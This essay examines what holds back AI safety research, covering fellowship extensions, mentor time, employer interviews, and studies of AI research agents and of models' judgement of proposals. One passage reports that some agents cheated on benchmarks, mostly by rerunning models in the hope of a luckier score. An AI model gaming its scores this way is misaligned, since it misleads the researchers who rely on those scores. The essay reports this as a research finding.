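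The extra months may not explain the whole gap, because MATS gives extensions to people who have already shown promise and might have published more anyway. Most applicants succeed, but fellows also choose whether to apply. A promising result is a good reason to stay, and a failed project or a job offer from a company that publishes little is a good reason to leave. The ".1" group has also grown from about half of cohort 5 to more than three-quarters of cohort 8, so the people outside it may be increasingly unusual. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got an extension with those who narrowly missed one, but MATS rejects so few that it would probably have to combine several cohorts.

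The low figure for cohort 9 mostly reflects timing. These fellows had had about six months to publish, while those in cohort 6 had had about two years, and a conference decision alone can take months. Cohort 9 also has no ".1" group yet, so the 87 probably include people who were still working on their extensions. (Another table in the same analysis gives 13 published fellows instead of 12.)

These figures also don't show how many projects the fellows abandoned. A fellow without a publication may have dropped the project, still be writing it up, or have produced something other than a paper. A fellow with a publication may have written it about a different project after leaving. MATS would need to track projects as well as fellows to find out how much work gets lost.

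An extension makes sense when important experiments are missing and the original researcher wants to keep going. If the experiments are done and the researcher just dislikes writing, they may spend a six-month extension running more experiments instead of writing the paper.

### An organisation that takes the project on

A research organisation can provide colleagues, computing and a salary together. The project then has to fit what the organisation already wants to do.

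Redwood Research helps people finish projects partly through MATS, where it hosts fellows. Its researchers pitch projects in a shared stream alongside people from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. Fellows have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Fellows in this stream frequently get funding and mentorship to finish their projects after the program, and according to MATS this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Fellows can pitch ideas too, but much of this help goes to projects that a senior researcher wanted done from the start. An outsider with a half-finished project would first have to interest one of these researchers in it.

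FAR.AI is a research non-profit co-founded by Adam Gleave, who helped edit the grokking paper. In April 2026, FAR.AI and Redwood held a conference for 200 people from research, engineering and policy on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Events like this help teams find readers for finished work and may help them find collaborators, but a team shouldn't count on either organisation to take over its draft.

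Other programmes plan for a paper from the beginning. LASR Labs, in London, puts small teams under an experienced supervisor for about three months to write one. This suits people who want to learn the whole process but does little for a project that has already stalled elsewhere. Apart Research runs short hackathons and then helps some of the promising teams turn their entries into papers. This is closer to what Chan had in mind because the teams arrive with a preliminary result, although they still do most of the writing themselves.

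## Whether writing, supervision or judgement is scarcest

A stalled project may need somebody to write it up, supervise it, or judge whether the result is worth finishing. In 2023 the same few experienced people usually did all three, so Chan's proposal competed with mentoring for their time. As of late 2026, AI systems do much of the drafting and experimental work for a few dollars an hour, and fellowships have many more mentors, though perhaps not many more hours of mentoring. Judgement now looks like the scarcest of the three, but the most direct test of judgement is small, and the experts who supplied its answers often disagreed at first.

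### More mentors, but perhaps not more mentoring

In summer 2023, just before Chan published his list, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* names mentor time as the main bottleneck. MATS accepted only 69 of 461 applicants even for the training phase. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives slightly better numbers for the following cohort. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

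| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

This apparently huge improvement may be overstated, because the ratio counts every mentor equally, however many hours they spend mentoring. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years, as many as the whole summer 2023 cohort, and counts as one mentor. So does someone who co-mentors a colleague's project and attends meetings when needed.

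Fellows may not be getting more of their mentors' time, however. In 2023, mentors often had one or two hours a week to discuss a fellow's research. In 2026, MATS tells fellows to expect at least one. If every fellow gets exactly one hour a week alone with a mentor, the average mentor gave four hours a week in 2023 and gives 1.2 now. Having fewer fellows per mentor could therefore have reduced each mentor's workload without giving any fellow more time. Some fellows certainly get more than the minimum, but MATS would need to publish hours per fellow to show whether the average has risen.

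Chan's remark in late 2024 that more and more mentors were going back to their own research is consistent with this. A mentor who cuts back from six fellows to one stays on the list. The 2023 ratio wasn't a clean measure of mentor supply either, because MATS was also short of money that summer and limited places as a result. One mentor took nobody because they found no applicant good enough.

### What employers told MATS

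MATS has also interviewed employers and funders twice about which kinds of people they lack. In winter and spring 2024, its staff held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. The staff sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and often start new research agendas. Iterators are strong experimentalists who move quickly from one result to the next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are strongest at communicating and managing people or projects. The paper-finisher Chan describes would be an Amplifier with an Iterator's experience.

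Most employers wanted Iterators, though organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators. Few wanted Connectors, but that may not mean much, since most small organisations already have a founder with an agenda. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

MATS ran the second round in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who conducted and analysed all the interviews, calls the result a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. Technical organisations had plenty of junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them, sometimes even when they had the money to hire. They therefore took only people who needed little supervision. (Some larger organisations had room for juniors but couldn't get approval for the posts.)

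Employers also told Teichman that a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate was better evidence than publications. At the end of summer 2023, 75 per cent of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle. They may have been overrating publications and underrating a reference from a senior co-author, although finishing a paper together is a good way to get that reference.

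Supervisors can be scarce even though MATS has 100 mentors, because a fellowship mentor commits to a few hours a week for a summer, whereas an employer needs someone to supervise a new researcher for years. Chan had wondered whether the problem would solve itself. For supervision it apparently hasn't, since employers in late 2025 described much the same shortage that he had described in 2023. MATS did not check how well the 2024 answers had held up, so it can't tell whether the shortage has eased a little.

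### Managers and generalists

Others think the field is shorter of people who run things. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said this to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". The job requires some familiarity with the research, management experience and good interpersonal skills, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it.

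The same article makes a case for generalists. It calls for founders, communicators, executives who have managed teams of 30 or more, and people happy to do operations and other support work. It argues that as AI systems do more of the work, organisations will need experienced managers to check the output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had already called managers its most important hire.

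Most of the people making these claims have an interest in them. MATS hires research managers and trains researchers, and 80,000 Hours ends its article by sending readers to its job board. The sources aren't independent either, because Kidd also managed the first interview study and gave direction on the second. The claims could still be right, and Teichman's main finding, that employers can't absorb the juniors they already see, is awkward for a programme that trains juniors. But the 80,000 Hours article lists five shortages without ranking them, and neither it nor MATS reports how long posts stay empty or how fast pay is rising, which would be better evidence of scarcity than impressions.

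It is more useful to compare how quickly the field could get more of each kind of person. The 2024 interviewers thought that management and communication skills were plentiful outside AI safety, and Kidd agrees that a great research manager often needn't be a great researcher. Cameron Holmes, for example, came to the job from finance. An organisation that offers enough money and status can probably find a manager within months, while a researcher who can judge other people's results takes years to train. Ordinary recruitment therefore seems more likely to fix the manager shortage, but hiring managers saves senior researchers time without replacing them.

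### Drafting and running experiments

Writing and the experimental work that goes with it have changed most since 2023. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", and they built AI agents to supply some of the missing labour.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, giving teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception and a tendency to go along with users' mistaken beliefs. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score from a set of benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other four and repeated the process, for up to 48 hours.

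Before training, each agent also writes a "mini-paper" with an abstract, a motivation, at least five references and enough detail for somebody to repeat the work. The system freezes the text before any results come in, so the agent can't revise it to fit them. A separate AI monitor compares the mini-paper with the code, and rejects the method if the two differ or if the paper omits something a reader would need. This procedure records what the agents predicted and how many things they tried, which human teams often fail to record.

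Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that rate, the 190 hours that Gavin Leech spent on *Activation Addition* would cost $760. This probably understates the cost of using agents, because it leaves out computing for the experiments and assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth as much as an hour of Leech's. Even so, a junior researcher who can't afford a technical writer can now pay for an agent to produce a first draft, a related-work section and runs with a few extra random seeds.

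Somebody still has to read the agents' output, which included 1,601 proposed methods, each with its own mini-paper. Chen and colleagues concede that this is far more than people could inspect by rerunning the methods. Chan complained that useful work got lost because nobody wrote it down, but it could also get lost when agents write everything down and nobody knows which pages to read.

The drafts also need a competent editor. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers spot and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A junior author may well accept a fluent paragraph that overstates a result.

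Reviewers already had more to read before the current models arrived. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from about 12,300 in 2023 to about 21,600 in 2025. At three reviews per paper, the increase would require nearly 28,000 more reviews. The field was growing anyway, so AI drafting explains only an unknown part of the increase. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, partly because language models had made them easy to produce. ICLR told authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for whatever the models wrote. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Authors probably can't count on reviewers to catch errors they missed themselves.

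The writing problem has partly gone away, as Chan thought it might, though little of this is due to practice. Drafting, formatting and routine experiments take little effort. Deciding what the paper should claim and recovering whatever the team never recorded are still hard.

### Choosing what is worth doing

The agents also beat people at coming up with methods. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for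 the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. But an agent that can try 150 methods in two days still has an advantage over someone with one good idea, and that advantage may be all that matters for a fault with reliable benchmarks.

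It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the ideas were judged mostly by benchmark scores. An agent doesn't need to know in advance which idea is good if it can try them all and keep the one that scores best. The paper now has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. It also reports cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, as human researchers sometimes do.

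Most alignment projects have no score to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based partly on questions behind real projects. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

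The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human would agree on 77 per cent. They drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had discussed it in a different pair, which is like asking two people to score one proposal each, and checked whether the scores gave the same winner. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

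With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals addressed the same question, which is closer to the choice a team faces halfway through a project. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question as posed. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason not to let a model choose between two plans for the same paper.

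Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both are among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Models don't seem to gain this kind of judgement automatically as their general abilities improve.

The test may be measuring the wrong thing, though, because nobody carried out the proposals and the answer counted as right is whichever one a few researchers preferred. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for confident judgements made afterwards, and some of the earlier disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

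*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, so it doesn't rely only on opinion. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped in 2025. The proposals matched the tasks and methods that researchers used in 2026, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated those proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Published papers have an unfair advantage on expected success, because their ideas have already held up in experiments. Still, the ratings support the view that writing is no longer the main difficulty.

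There is little sign so far that Chan's problem is easing for judgement. Drafts and experiments that are easier to produce give senior researchers more to assess, and employers already lack the researchers best placed to assess it. The discussions in *TASTE* suggest one modest remedy: two experienced people score a project separately, then discuss it before the team commits another three months. That takes more senior time at the start, but much less than supervising a paper that the team should have dropped.
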